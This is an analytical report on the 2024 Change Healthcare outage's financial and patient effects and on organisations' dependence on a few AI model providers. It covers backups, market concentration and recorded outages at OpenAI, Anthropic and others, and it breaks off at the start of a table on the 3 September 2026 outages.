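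Some delayed claims were at risk of never being paid. Contracts in Washington State gave care providers as little as 60 days from the date of treatment to file a claim. If they missed the deadline, the insurer would not pay and they could not bill the patient. On the 54th day of the outage, the commissioner asked insurers to waive these deadlines, six days before the shortest would expire for patients treated on the day of the attack. A practice that took the 60 to 90 days mentioned at the trial to switch could have lost some income.

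### Was it a cascade?

The outage fits the definition of a cascading failure, and in some cases it spread in several steps. For instance, it disabled athenaOne, which left a cancer clinic unable to schedule patients normally. But the disruption usually spread no further than a care provider. The Office of Financial Research notes that a care provider's failure typically does not cause widespread disruption among related organisations, whereas a financial firm's failure can set off a chain of others.

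Bank failures can spread because banks lend to one another. A failed bank may leave others with losses they can't absorb, and frightened depositors may withdraw money even from sound banks. Medical practices rarely lend to each other. When one closes, its staff, landlord and suppliers lose income, but a nearby practice may gain patients.

A care provider can still harm others by sending them too many patients. *Something to Talk About* (Kweon, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a study of social media posts about healthcare ransomware, cites earlier research that found effects on patients at hospitals near an attacked one, because those hospitals suddenly had to take in its emergency cases. Those attacks disabled hospitals' own systems, which the attack on Change did not. But a similar overload could follow if a cash shortage closed the only hospital in a rural area.

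A few care providers closed or sold their businesses. The Office of Financial Research credits emergency money from UnitedHealth and the government with keeping the damage inside the health system. Without that money, the damage might have spread further, though how far is uncertain.

The outage can fairly be called a cascade where it spread from Change to its customers, and sometimes on to their customers. Among medical practices, it was closer to a common-cause failure. Thousands stopped being paid in the same weeks because they shared a supplier, and few of them caused another to fail. Relief had to reach each practice separately because a loan to one mainly saves that practice, whereas rescuing a bank in time can also save others that have lent to it.

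## How much harm was measured, and did emergency money reach those who needed it?

Almost every hospital that answered a survey in March 2024 said the outage had hurt its finances. Payment records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, suggest that the damage was very uneven. About nine in ten hospitals took no emergency advance from Medicare. The typical hospital in this group received about as much Medicare revenue in the six weeks after the attack as in the same weeks of 2023, according to Healthcare Dive (2025). Among the hospitals that took an advance, Medicare revenue fell by about two-thirds.

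### What hospitals and practices reported

The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) sent a survey to every US hospital and collected nearly 1,000 responses between 9 and 12 March, in the third week of the outage. Of these hospitals, 94% reported a financial impact, more than half called it "significant or serious", and 67% said that changing clearinghouses was difficult or very difficult. A third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue, according to the association's later review (AHA, 2025).

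The association's list of hospitals, which Kweon and colleagues used in their study of social media, has 6,225 entries, so about five in six did not respond. Hospitals in trouble had more reason to answer. If none of the hospitals that didn't respond was harmed, the 94% would fall to about 15% of all hospitals. The true share is surely far higher, but we can't tell from the survey how much higher.

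The association's review says that 60% of hospitals "reported requiring" two weeks to three months to return to normal once Change was fully working again. This must have been a forecast, because the hospitals answered by 12 March, before Change's main claims systems were back.

Most hospitals worked around the outage, using methods such as manual processing. 81% of respondents said these workarounds were only somewhat successful, and 11% said they were unsuccessful. The AHA told a House subcommittee in April that nearly half called the cost "significant or serious".

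Doctors' practices had smaller financial reserves. In the American Medical Association's first informal survey, 55% of respondents had used personal funds to cover practice expenses, 44% could not buy supplies and 31% could not make payroll. Only 15% had reduced their office hours, so it appears that many owners were using their own money to stay open. More than 1,400 people took part, mostly from practices with ten or fewer doctors, but only 786 answered these questions.

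The share using personal funds was 62% in the association's second survey, in late April. About a quarter of respondents said that their revenue in the previous week was more than 70% below normal, so some practices were still in serious trouble two months after the attack. Comparing the two surveys doesn't show that conditions had worsened, because the respondents were different, and practices that had recovered had little reason to answer the second.

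### What the claims and payment data show

Kodiak Solutions, which sells billing analytics, had better data than a survey could provide because its software tracks claims as they leave its customers' systems. Its *Cyberattack on healthcare claims processor costing hospitals $2 billion a week* (2024) covers more than 1,850 hospitals and 250,000 physicians. Kodiak estimated the cash value of their claims each week and compared it with the average from 1 January to 17 February.

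The value of claims sent by Kodiak's customers fell by more than a quarter in the first week, and by early March it was down to 63% of normal. The latest weekly shortfall was $2.53 billion, which implies that these customers usually sent about $6.8 billion in claims a week. The total shortfall through 9 March was $6.3 billion. Kodiak's customers may not be typical, and the data end while Change was still offline.

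Strata Decision Technology, another analytics company, compared payments to more than 1,600 hospitals in the first quarter of 2024 with those in the previous quarter, adjusting for the usual delays in processing claims, according to HFMA. AHA's *Delayed or missing payments increased for hospitals in first quarter* (2024) reports that hospitals received 16.5% to 17.9% less than expected for the quarter, depending on their size.

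A figure for the whole quarter understates the severity of the outage, because the attack came on day 52 of 91. If the entire gap arose in the 40 days from the attack onward, hospitals were missing about 38% to 41% of the payments they expected in those days. This is close to Kodiak's 37%, although the two companies measured different things. Strata's report says only that the disruption "contributed to" the gap, so other causes may account for some of it.

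Large and small hospitals missed nearly the same share of their incoming payments, so the small ones suffered more mainly because they had less cash in reserve.

### Was the money late or lost?

Most of the missing money was paid late. Kodiak described the $6.3 billion as delayed payments. Medicare revenue at the hospitals that took federal advances rose above its 2023 level in April and May as delayed claims went through, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency* (2025).

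Payments recovered more slowly than claims processing. In late April, HFMA and a research firm surveyed 137 health system executives. Among those who used Change as their main clearinghouse, 83% said most or all of their claims processing had returned, but only 50% said the same of receiving payments (HFMA, *Cyberattack on Change Healthcare brings turmoil to healthcare operations nationwide*, 2024). The Office of Financial Research, citing Strata, reports that on 30 June the smallest care providers were still about 7% short of the Medicare revenue they had expected for January to March. Some of that missing revenue may have arrived later.

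A delayed payment can become a permanent loss if the payer refuses the claim. In the American Medical Association's second survey, 27% of respondents said that payers had refused claims for missing filing deadlines. Nixon Peabody's *Change Healthcare cybersecurity breach impact on healthcare providers* (2025), a law firm's briefing, also attributes a rise in refusals to formatting problems. Practices can appeal or resubmit refused claims, so not every refusal is a permanent loss.

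The extra costs are more clearly permanent. One practice told the American Medical Association that it had spent $50,000 on overtime, and another was borrowing from its bank at 14% interest. At that rate, a three-month loan of $100,000 costs about $3,500, even if every delayed claim is eventually paid in full. Insurance did not help much. The Office of Financial Research cites an insurance data firm's forecast of over $250 million in insured losses, but says that most business losses would be uninsured.

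An analyst at the credit rating agency Moody's told HFMA's conference in June 2024 that the attack had been "a manageable headache" for the hospitals Moody's rates and that any remaining financial effect would be minimal. This is probably right for large non-profit hospitals that can borrow easily, but it doesn't show how a practice with five doctors fared. Nobody appears to have published a national total for the revenue that care providers never recovered.

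### Federal advances

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began offering advance payments on 9 March, 17 days after the attack. A care provider had to apply and confirm that the attack had disrupted its Medicare claims. It could receive up to 30 days' worth of Medicare payments, based on its average from August to October 2023, according to America's Essential Hospitals' *CMS offers payments to Change Healthcare cyberattack victims* (2024).

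The advances were short-term loans, and CMS began to recover the money at once by withholding payment for the care provider's new Medicare claims. A hospital that took a full advance and could not bill Medicare for six weeks would have 42 days' worth of claims to send when it reconnected, and the first 30 days' worth would go towards repaying the advance. If the hospital still owed anything after 90 days, CMS would demand the balance and charge interest. The American Hospital Association complained that the rates for this interest were very high, and that CMS's powers were limited because the government had not declared an emergency, as it had during the COVID-19 pandemic.

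By June, CMS had advanced about $2.55 billion to hospitals and other institutions and $717 million to physicians and other suppliers, according to AAFP's *Change Healthcare cyberattack update* (2024). It closed the programme on 12 July. HFMA reports that CMS had recovered 96% of the money by mid-June and took this as a sign that the effects of the outage had largely subsided, at least in Medicare. CMS deducted repayments from new claims, so the high recovery rate indicates that Medicare claims were flowing again. But CMS could recover an advance in full even from a hospital that was never paid for some of its old claims.

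### Who received the advances?

In a paper published in *Health Affairs* in December 2025, Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and three co-authors examined how well the advances matched hospitals' losses. They obtained CMS's payment records through a freedom of information request (McDill, 2025, *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program*). They compared nearly 4,400 hospitals' Medicare revenue from 19 February to 31 March 2024 with that from the same six weeks of 2023.

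CMS advanced $3.3 billion to 8,538 care providers. About $2.2 billion of this went to 476 hospitals, 11% of those in the study. Their Medicare revenue fell by 66%, which McDill reports as the average and Healthcare Dive as the median. Most of them still received more than they had lost, and the median surplus was $314,302. About a third received at least $1 million too much, and another third received too little, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS' Change Healthcare hack relief funds overpaid most receiving hospitals* (2025).

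The formula explains most of this pattern. A hospital could receive 30 days' worth of Medicare revenue whether it had lost 20% of that revenue or 90%. Over 42 days, a 20% loss came to about eight days' worth, a 66% loss to about 28, and a 90% loss to about 38. The 30 days' worth could therefore cover losses of up to about 71%.

"Overpayment" exaggerates the waste, because the hospitals had to repay the surplus. Borrowing $314,302 for 90 days at 5% annual interest would cost less than $4,000, so the typical hospital gained very little from the excess. It may also have needed the money, since the researchers measured only Medicare losses, and a hospital with a Medicare surplus could have been short of payments from private insurers.

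A more serious problem is that CMS missed many badly affected hospitals. The researchers found 312 that received no advance even though their Medicare revenue had fallen at least as much as the median recipient's. These hospitals were more likely to be small, rural and independent of any health system. Because the threshold is the median, about half of the 476 recipients, or 238, also had declines that large. That makes roughly 550 badly affected hospitals, more than half of which received nothing from the programme.

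It is unclear why they did not take part. Some may not have known about the programme or had the staff to apply, and others may have had enough cash or disliked the repayment terms. The study also leaves out loans from UnitedHealth, which some of the 312 may have received. Still, small rural hospitals are the least likely to have large reserves, so it would be odd if most of them had not needed the money.

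The researchers suggest making the standard advance smaller, adding more for care providers with unusually severe losses, and contacting those that might not otherwise apply. The last two proposals seem more valuable than the first. A smaller standard advance would save the government little, since advances are repaid, and would leave some hospitals with less than they need in the next outage.

### UnitedHealth's loans

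UnitedHealth announced its own loan programme on 1 March, eight days before CMS acted. On 4 March the American Hospital Association told the company that very few hospitals were eligible and that the terms were "shockingly onerous". The programme then grew to $6.5 billion in loans by 30 April and reportedly to about $9 billion in the end, almost three times as much as CMS advanced.

The loans carried no interest. According to HFMA, the company said care providers would not have to finish repaying until 45 business days after they decided their cash flow was back to normal. These stated terms are much more generous than CMS's, because the borrower decides when the 45 days start. Some borrowers are now suing over what they describe as early demands for repayment, so the terms may have been less generous in practice.

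Among respondents to the American Medical Association's first survey, UnitedHealth's loans reached more small practices than the federal advances did. Of the 443 who answered a question about financial help, nearly 25% had received some from UnitedHealth, 12% from CMS, and only 4.5% from other insurers, which were holding money they would normally have paid out by then. The most common source was the respondents' own finances, at 55%.

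### Was it enough?

The Office of Financial Research compared the $9.7 billion in CMS advances and UnitedHealth loans through April with the $375 billion in claims that Change normally processes in a quarter. The aid equaled about 2.6% of those claims, and the office concluded that it was probably inadequate, especially for small care providers. Using the later total for UnitedHealth's loans raises the share only to about 3.3%.

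This ratio greatly understates how much of the need the aid met. The $375 billion covers 13 weeks, but many care providers had found another way to submit claims before then. That figure may also include charges that payers would never have paid. Large hospitals with months of cash in reserve could wait for their money without a loan.

Kodiak's data allow a better but still crude comparison. Its 1,850 hospitals are about 30% of the national total. If the rest of the country was short by the same amount per hospital, care providers nationwide were missing about $21 billion by 9 March, and the $9.7 billion in aid was 46% of that. Kodiak's hospitals may be larger than average, which would make the $21 billion too high. But the shortfall kept growing after 9 March, so the aid probably covered less than half of the shortfall's peak.

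In other ways, both ratios overstate how much the aid helped. They are based on the total eventually lent, but CMS opened its programme only on 9 March, and many practices had payrolls to meet before then. They also include money lent to hospitals with a surplus, but that money could not help a rural hospital that received nothing. The Office of Financial Research is therefore probably right that the aid was inadequate for many small care providers, but the 2.6% is weak evidence for this. The 312 hospitals and the doctors who paid their staff out of their own savings are much stronger evidence.

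### Were patients harmed?

No published study appears to have measured how many patients died, became sicker or missed prescriptions because of the Change outage. McDill says future research will examine the disruption to clinical care. NIHCM's *The Effect of Hospital Ransomware Attacks on Health Care Delivery*, the record of a grant to Neprash to study patient outcomes, lists three publications. One is the paper on relief money, and the other two are about attacks on hospitals themselves, so their findings can't simply be applied to the Change outage.

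Some patients were probably harmed. In the American Hospital Association's survey, 74% of hospitals reported a direct impact on patient care, and nearly 40% said patients had difficulty getting care because of delays in insurers' requirements, such as prior authorisation. "Impact" could mean anything from a longer wait at the front desk to a cancelled operation. In HFMA's survey in late April, 20% of executives whose main clearinghouse was Change said the strain was affecting patient care. In the American Medical Association's second survey, a quarter of respondents said patients were still having trouble getting prescriptions filled, seven weeks after UnitedHealth reported that nearly all pharmacies could process claims again.

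Kweon and colleagues provide the most specific accounts of what happened to patients. They found 442 posts on Reddit and 40 on Facebook about the attack, and about 15% of them described patients who could not get essential medicines without paying out of pocket. One person with type 1 diabetes faced a bill of $1,000 for insulin. Another left two chemotherapy drugs at the pharmacy because they cost more than $1,000. The researchers could not verify most of these stories, and people who got their medicine as usual had no reason to post about it, so the posts can't show how many patients were harmed.

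Harm to patients would be unusually difficult to count properly, because researchers often use insurance claims to find out whether patients have collected their medicines, and the outage stopped those claims. A missing claim could mean that the patient went without the drug, paid cash for it, or received it from a pharmacist who trusted that the insurer would pay later.

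## How far do organisations depend on a single model provider?

An organisation can depend on a model provider that it has no contract with, just as Children's National Hospital depended on Change. In a survey of 1,000 executives in early 2026 for the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, only 9% claimed an excellent understanding of the AI vendors, models and infrastructure they depend on. "Excellent" is a high bar, and IBM sells services that help companies control these dependencies. But a company that hasn't traced its suppliers may first learn of one during an outage.

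### The layers under one product

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that listens while a doctor sees a patient and then drafts the medical note. The hospital's contract is with the software vendor. The vendor's software turns the conversation into text and sends it to a model provider, whose model writes the draft. That model runs on specialised chips in a data centre that often belongs to a separate cloud company. A network company may carry the messages and filter out attacks.

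| Layer | Its part in writing the note | Does the hospital have a contract with it? | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (the deployer) | Records the visit and checks the draft | – | Only this hospital loses the tool |
| Software vendor | Sends the text to the model and files the draft in the patient's record | Yes | All of the vendor's customers lose the tool |
| Model provider | Runs the model that writes the draft | Usually not | Many vendors' products stop, unless they can use another model |
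| Cloud and network companies | Run the data centre and carry the messages | Usually not for this tool | Several model providers and vendors may stop together |
| Chip makers | Supply the processors | No | Running services continue, but expanding or repairing them becomes harder |

AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, also depend on a few cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud services that agents run on, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents. Buying the same model through a second cloud company protects an organisation if the first cloud fails, but not if the model provider withdraws the model.

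An insurer can depend on a model provider through several other companies. It might hire a contractor to review prior-authorisation requests, and the contractor might use a software vendor's tool to summarise medical records. If that tool relies on OpenAI's models, the insurer is three contracts away from OpenAI. The vendor could also change model providers without the insurer noticing.

Many organisations probably depend on a model provider indirectly, because many companies buy finished AI products instead of building their own. More than half of companies' AI spending in 2025 went to applications, according to Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic. Counting only a provider's direct customers therefore misses many of the organisations that depend on it.

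Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on British financial firms, points out that a single firm cannot see how many others rely on the same few models. Even a firm's own list of suppliers may not show how far it depends on one provider. If a hospital's five software vendors all use the same model provider, one outage could stop all their tools.

### How concentrated is the market?

More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Most of the models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for connecting business software to language models in late 2025. Trout and colleagues put the three companies' share at about 80%.

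Sources disagree about which company leads. Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic first. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 large companies by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put OpenAI first. Each firm invests in the company its own survey ranked first.

Two other sources also differ on which provider leads. OpenAI led in an Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 respondents, whose results SaaStr published. Anthropic led in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which is based on payment records from American businesses that use Ramp's company cards and payment software.

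| Measure | Who gives it | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of companies' working use of models, mid-2025 | Menlo Ventures | 32% | 25% |
| Large companies running its models in production, January 2026 | Wang and colleagues | 44% | 78% |
| Companies that use its models and plan to continue, March 2026 | SaaStr | 48% | 56% |
| Businesses that pay it, August 2026 | Ramp | 43.8% | 39.8% |

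The first row gives shares of total use, which add up to 100% across all model providers. The other rows count customers, and a company that uses both providers appears in both columns. A business with one cheap subscription counts the same as one that runs its whole customer service on the model, so these rows show how widely companies use a provider but not how much losing it would harm them.

OpenAI has the largest share of spending in these sources, about 56% of what the companies in Wang and colleagues' survey spend on models. This is close to Change's share of medical claims, but positions in the AI market shift much faster. Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, whereas Change reported keeping all its largest customers. Companies can evidently move between model providers over a year or two, but in an outage they would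 have to do so in hours or days.

### Why several models are not the same as a backup

Wang and colleagues' survey is also the source of the claim that 81% of enterprises use three or more model families (lines of related models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude). The figure covers use "in testing or production", so it includes a company that relies on one family and is only testing two others.

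Less than a year earlier, the figure for the same measure was 68%. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 37% of companies used five or more models, up from 29% the previous year. The two measures are easy to confuse, but that survey counted models, and a company can use five models from one provider.

The 81% figure covers only large companies already using AI, and the sample was not random. The survey's production figures suggest much less overlap. If 78% of the companies ran OpenAI's models in production and 44% ran Anthropic's, then between 22% and 44% ran both.

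Ramp's customers include many smaller businesses. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52% of customers that used Anthropic or OpenAI in spring 2026 used both. Given each company's share of customers at the time, this implies that about 23% of all businesses on Ramp used both. Kharazian's earlier *Anthropic's breakout month* put the share that paid both at 16%, twice the level of a year before. Okta, which sells login software, found that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026. The use of several model providers is clearly growing, but the 81% figure is a poor guide to how common it is among ordinary businesses.

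Even an organisation that uses three model providers may have no backup for any of its tasks. Suppose a hospital uses one provider for medical notes, a second for billing codes and a third for letters appealing against refused claims. If each provider is unavailable on 1% of days and their outages are unrelated, the hospital loses at least one tool on about 3% of days. With a single provider, it would lose all three tools on 1% of days.

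Spreading the tasks across providers makes losing all of them at once much rarer, but losing some of them more common. If the note-taking tool could instead switch immediately to a backup model provider, the hospital would lose the tool only when both providers were down, which would happen on about 0.01% of days if their outages were unrelated. Some outages are related, so the true benefit would be smaller.

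Most companies seem to have several suppliers for reasons other than backup. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 survey, the main reason was that different models are better at different tasks, although some companies wanted to avoid dependence on one vendor. In IBM's survey, 73% of executives said their organisations mainly used two or more AI vendors. The leading reason was that different parts of the organisation had made their own choices, and deliberately reducing risk came last.

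A survey for Zapier, which sells software for connecting and swapping AI tools, gives a more favourable picture. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* (Flanigan, 2026) reports that 44% of 542 American executives said they used several vendors to spread risk, and 42% said they had contingency plans. But a hospital with three tools and no backups could also say that it used several vendors to spread risk.

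A second supplier still helps, because the company already has a contract with it and staff who know the product, but that supplier may not be able to take over the work. One executive told Wang and colleagues in 2025 that all their company's prompts, the written instructions a model follows, were tuned for OpenAI's models. The problem is worse for agents, because a change in how the model handles one step can disrupt every later step.

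The second account must also have a high enough usage limit. *ContinuityBench* (2026), which tests switching between model providers, describes trying a free Google account as an extra backup during development. The account allowed 15 requests a minute, far too few for a test with 100 conversations at once, and retries made the overload worse. Paid accounts have higher limits, but a company that has tried its backup with only a few requests does not know whether the backup can handle a full day's work.

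### How many could carry on without their main supplier?

Some tasks stop completely when their model provider fails. *ReqFusion* (2026), a tool that extracts requirements for new software from documents, originally used only OpenAI's GPT-4. Outages halted the extraction, and the developers later added other model providers. In other tasks AI only assists, and people can continue more slowly without it.

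Flanigan's survey is the closest to a count of how many organisations are in each position. Asked what would happen if their main AI vendor's services ended tomorrow, the executives answered as follows:

| Effect of losing the main AI vendor | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 6% |
| Less efficient, but core functions continue | 20% |
| At least one key function stops working properly | 47% |
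| The company relies on the vendor for most or all operations | 27% |

By this count, about a quarter could keep all their core functions running. In IBM's survey, 81% of respondents said a seven-day outage at their main AI vendor would have a severe or critical impact, and 57% said replacing a core model would require major changes or a complete rebuild.

Both companies sell products that address the problem, and both surveys asked about AI vendors, which could mean software vendors as well as model providers. The answers are also opinions, and executives can be badly wrong about this. In Flanigan's survey, 89% believed they could switch vendors within four weeks, but 58% of those who had tried said the move failed or took much more effort than expected. In IBM's survey, 56% said moving their core AI systems to another vendor would take at least six months.

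Payment records suggest that people still direct most business use of AI. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' AI use falls sharply at weekends, much like their other spending. If agents were doing most of the work around the clock, use should be more even. This is some evidence that AI mostly assists, but not strong evidence, because a fully automatic tool for processing medical bills would also be used less on Sundays, when clinics see fewer patients. Even people who direct an AI tool may no longer be able to do the same amount of work without it.

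It is therefore reasonable to guess that about a quarter of organisations could keep their critical work going, but this is not a measurement. A better study would switch off the main model for a day and record which tasks continued.

### What would stop in a hospital or insurer?

Health care already has examples of indirect dependence on OpenAI. Microsoft's note-taking tool for doctors, Dragon Copilot, descends from a product that its subsidiary Nuance announced in March 2023 and built partly on GPT-4. The next month, Microsoft and Epic, whose records software many large American hospitals use, announced that they would add OpenAI's models to that software. One of the first uses was drafting replies to patients' messages. A hospital that used both products could depend on OpenAI for both while having contracts only with Microsoft and Epic. Vendors can change or add models, so these products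 may use different ones now.

Some health organisations may deal with a model provider directly. In 2025 Wang and colleagues found that companies in most industries were moving from building their own AI tools to buying them, but that concerns about privacy and regulation had kept health care from doing the same. Their later survey included only about ten health care companies, too few to estimate how much of the industry depends on each model provider.

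The effect of an outage would depend on the task:

| Task | What AI can do | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Note-taking | Draft the note from the conversation | The doctor writes it, and works longer or sees fewer patients |
| Coding | Suggest billing codes from the note | Trained staff choose the codes, if the hospital still employs enough of them |
| Claims | Find errors before the claim goes out, and draft appeals | Claims still go out, but with more errors or slower appeals |
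| Prior authorisation | Collect the evidence for a request, or summarise it for the payer's reviewer | Staff do this by hand, and some patients wait longer |

In all four tasks, AI can assist people who could do the work themselves. Clearinghouses and payers also handled billions of electronic claims before these models existed, so a claim can still reach its payer when a model provider is down.

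In *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, Blier-Wong (2026) describes how a language model could detect from an adjuster's notes that an injury was getting worse, months before the payments rose. Without the model, the insurer would update its cost estimate later, but it could still pay the claim. Blier-Wong mostly discusses property and injury insurance, and warns that insurers that reuse the same models come to depend on shared providers.

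An AI tool that assists staff can become a necessity if the organisation cuts its workforce to the number needed when the tool is working. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient charts to code each day and employs ten coders, who can each handle 100 with an AI tool but only 60 without it. In an outage of ten working days, they would fall behind by 400 charts a day, leaving a backlog of 4,000.

When the tool returns, the coders can only just keep up with new charts. If they work 10% more than usual, they clear an extra 100 charts a day and need another 40 working days, or eight weeks, to catch up. Payers' filing deadlines can be as short as 60 days, so the hospital could lose money even though its coding never stopped. A hospital with five more coders could have handled 900 charts a day during the outage and finished with a backlog of only 1,000, but it would also have paid five salaries it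 didn't need when the tool was working.

### Do most developers keep backups?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that widespread reliance on a small number of models, including in health care, creates single points of failure. Trout and colleagues also call dependence on a few model providers a single point of failure, but they state that most application developers keep "hot backups" with other providers, meaning replacements ready to take over at once. One provider's failure would therefore not stop every product built on its models.

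Bengio and colleagues support their warning with research on how a fault in one model can spread to every product that uses it. This research supports the claim that many organisations share a risk. It does not show that they would be unable to replace a lost model in time, since that discussion gives no figures for how long outages last or how many products have a backup.

Another difference is that they worry mainly about faults and security weaknesses, and note that models from separate companies may share some of these. A backup from another company helps when the first model stops answering, but it may not help when both models make the same mistake.

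Trout and colleagues cite no source for their claim about backups, although they cite sources for most of the facts around it. Trout's co-authors include people at insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, some of whom may know what developers do in practice, but readers can't check the claim.

The claim could still be true, because it concerns the developers of AI applications, whereas IBM and Flanigan surveyed executives at companies that use AI. A software vendor has engineers who can build a backup and a strong reason to keep one, since a single outage can affect all of its customers. The developers of ReqFusion added one after their own outages. If most vendors have done the same, a hospital may have a backup without knowing it.

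Ramp's data give little evidence that ready-made backups are common among businesses in general. Only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp used routing platforms, which offer many models through one connection. The true share with access to a second model is higher, because businesses can also build their own connections or reach several models through a cloud company, but access alone does not give them a working backup.

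An outage would also put many backups under pressure at the same time. If Anthropic's models stopped and all their work moved elsewhere, the other model providers would have to handle about 47% more work than usual, based on Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 market shares. A developer may have tested its backup successfully when nobody else needed the same spare capacity.

Insurers are not yet willing to rely on these backups. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers manage the risk partly by refusing to cover large outages at model providers, and their report recommends excluding losses from such failures for now. The exclusions may reflect a lack of data more than evidence that backups fail. Either way, a deployer that loses income in such an outage may have to bear the loss itself.

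## What has happened when AI models became unavailable?

Large model providers' services fail often but usually come back within hours. Two longer disruptions in 2026 had political causes. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models, which were among the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time, and they stayed offline for nearly three weeks. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had decided to stop using all of Anthropic's models within six months.

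### Ordinary outages

Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected every incident reported up to the end of August 2024 on the public status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots imitate famous or fictional people. They covered eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, and the APIs through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

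Half of the incidents ended within about an hour. The average was about three hours because a few lasted much longer. More than 90% ended within ten hours, but 6–8% lasted more than a day.

An incident often affects only some users or requests rather than causing a full outage. ChatGPT had no outage on 89% of days, and by OpenAI's method it was available 99.66% of the time. That method counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes. If partial outages counted in full, ChatGPT's total outage time would almost double.

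The recovery times also depend on when a company starts counting. In a major ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, users' complaints began to rise almost half an hour before OpenAI opened its investigation. Its engineers then took nearly three hours to find the fault and ten minutes to fix it. Until they found it, nobody could have reliably told customers when service would return. Only about 6% of the companies' incident reports included a later account of the cause.

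More recent figures suggest that ChatGPT has stayed about as reliable, while Claude has become less so. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* cites the companies' own figures of 99.64% availability for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website over the 90 days to early September 2026, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. Claude had been available 99.84% of the time in the data that Chu and colleagues collected, so its share of time offline has nearly quadrupled, assuming that Anthropic still measures availability the same way.

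Individual incidents don't seem to have become much longer. In January 2026 IsDown counted 24 incidents at Anthropic, averaging 221 minutes, and 14 at OpenAI, averaging about 192 minutes. Both averages are close to the three-hour average from 2024. Anthropic's January incidents totaled about 89 hours, nearly seven times the downtime it reported for three months of the summer. The periods differ, but the gap is so large that most of the incident time was probably partial disruption rather than full downtime.

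*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents on Microsoft's own system for running AI models between April and June 2025. Roughly 96% affected only a single endpoint, one of the addresses at which customers reach a model. About 60% began in the software that runs the models, often when a request took too long, and about 20% began in the underlying machines and networks.

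In apparent contrast, Chu and colleagues found that 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of the services they tracked. Both findings can be true. Anthropic's website, API and developer console all use the same models, so one failing model disrupts all three. Microsoft's internal records also include faults that might never appear on a public status page.

### Did severe disruptions increase eightfold?

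User reports to the website Downdetector suggest that AI outages have become worse. Ookla analysed American reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026, in a study summarised by Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Ookla counted a day as a severe ("high-signal") disruption when a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, it found 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, counting a date twice if two services had severe disruptions.

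Claude accounts for 39 of the 51 days, but the method exaggerates its rise. Ookla compared each day's reports with the median for the whole 471-day period, and Claude had almost no reports for roughly the first 195 days. If those were its quietest days, Claude's daily reports have exceeded the median on about 85% of days since mid-July 2025. Ten times the median is therefore a low threshold for a service that had gained so many users by 2026.

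The other three services together had 12 severe days in early 2026, up from at most 6 a year earlier. ChatGPT had only two of the 12. The data's highest daily total, roughly 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, was also for ChatGPT, but it typically had fewer reports per day in April 2026 than in April 2025. These results agree with the companies' own availability figures, in which ChatGPT hardly changed and Claude became clearly worse, though by a factor closer to four than eight.

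User reports can't show how long a service was down, how many people were affected, or whether they lost any work. They mostly miss people who use a model through another company's software, who will probably complain to that company instead. The reports also don't identify the company at fault. Users of AI products noticed outages on 20 and 29 October 2025, but the failures were in Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services respectively, not in the models.

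### Do rival providers fail together?

Chu and colleagues found that outages clustered within companies. When Claude had an outage, Anthropic's API also had one that day 83% of the time; for ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, the figure was 49%. They found no correlation between different companies' outages, and concluded that customers could use one company's service as a backup for another's.

Their numbers for the two main chatbots are less reassuring. Claude had outages on 29 days, and ChatGPT also had one on seven of those days, or 24%. ChatGPT had outages on 11% of all days, so chance alone would produce about three shared days. Seven is a small number, and both services fail more often on weekdays, which makes shared days more likely even if the faults are unrelated. But the data don't establish that the two services fail independently.

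In at least one well-known case in that period, outages at different AI services overlapped. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT was down for nearly three hours, and Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had shorter problems the same morning, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024).

### The outages of 3 September 2026

More than two years later, Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok failed within an hour and a half of one another. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reconstructs how the outages began from the companies' status pages. Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026) gives the sequence of events at Anthropic, and Info-Tech Research Group gives the times for OpenAI and for Grok's recovery.

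| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | First improvement | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
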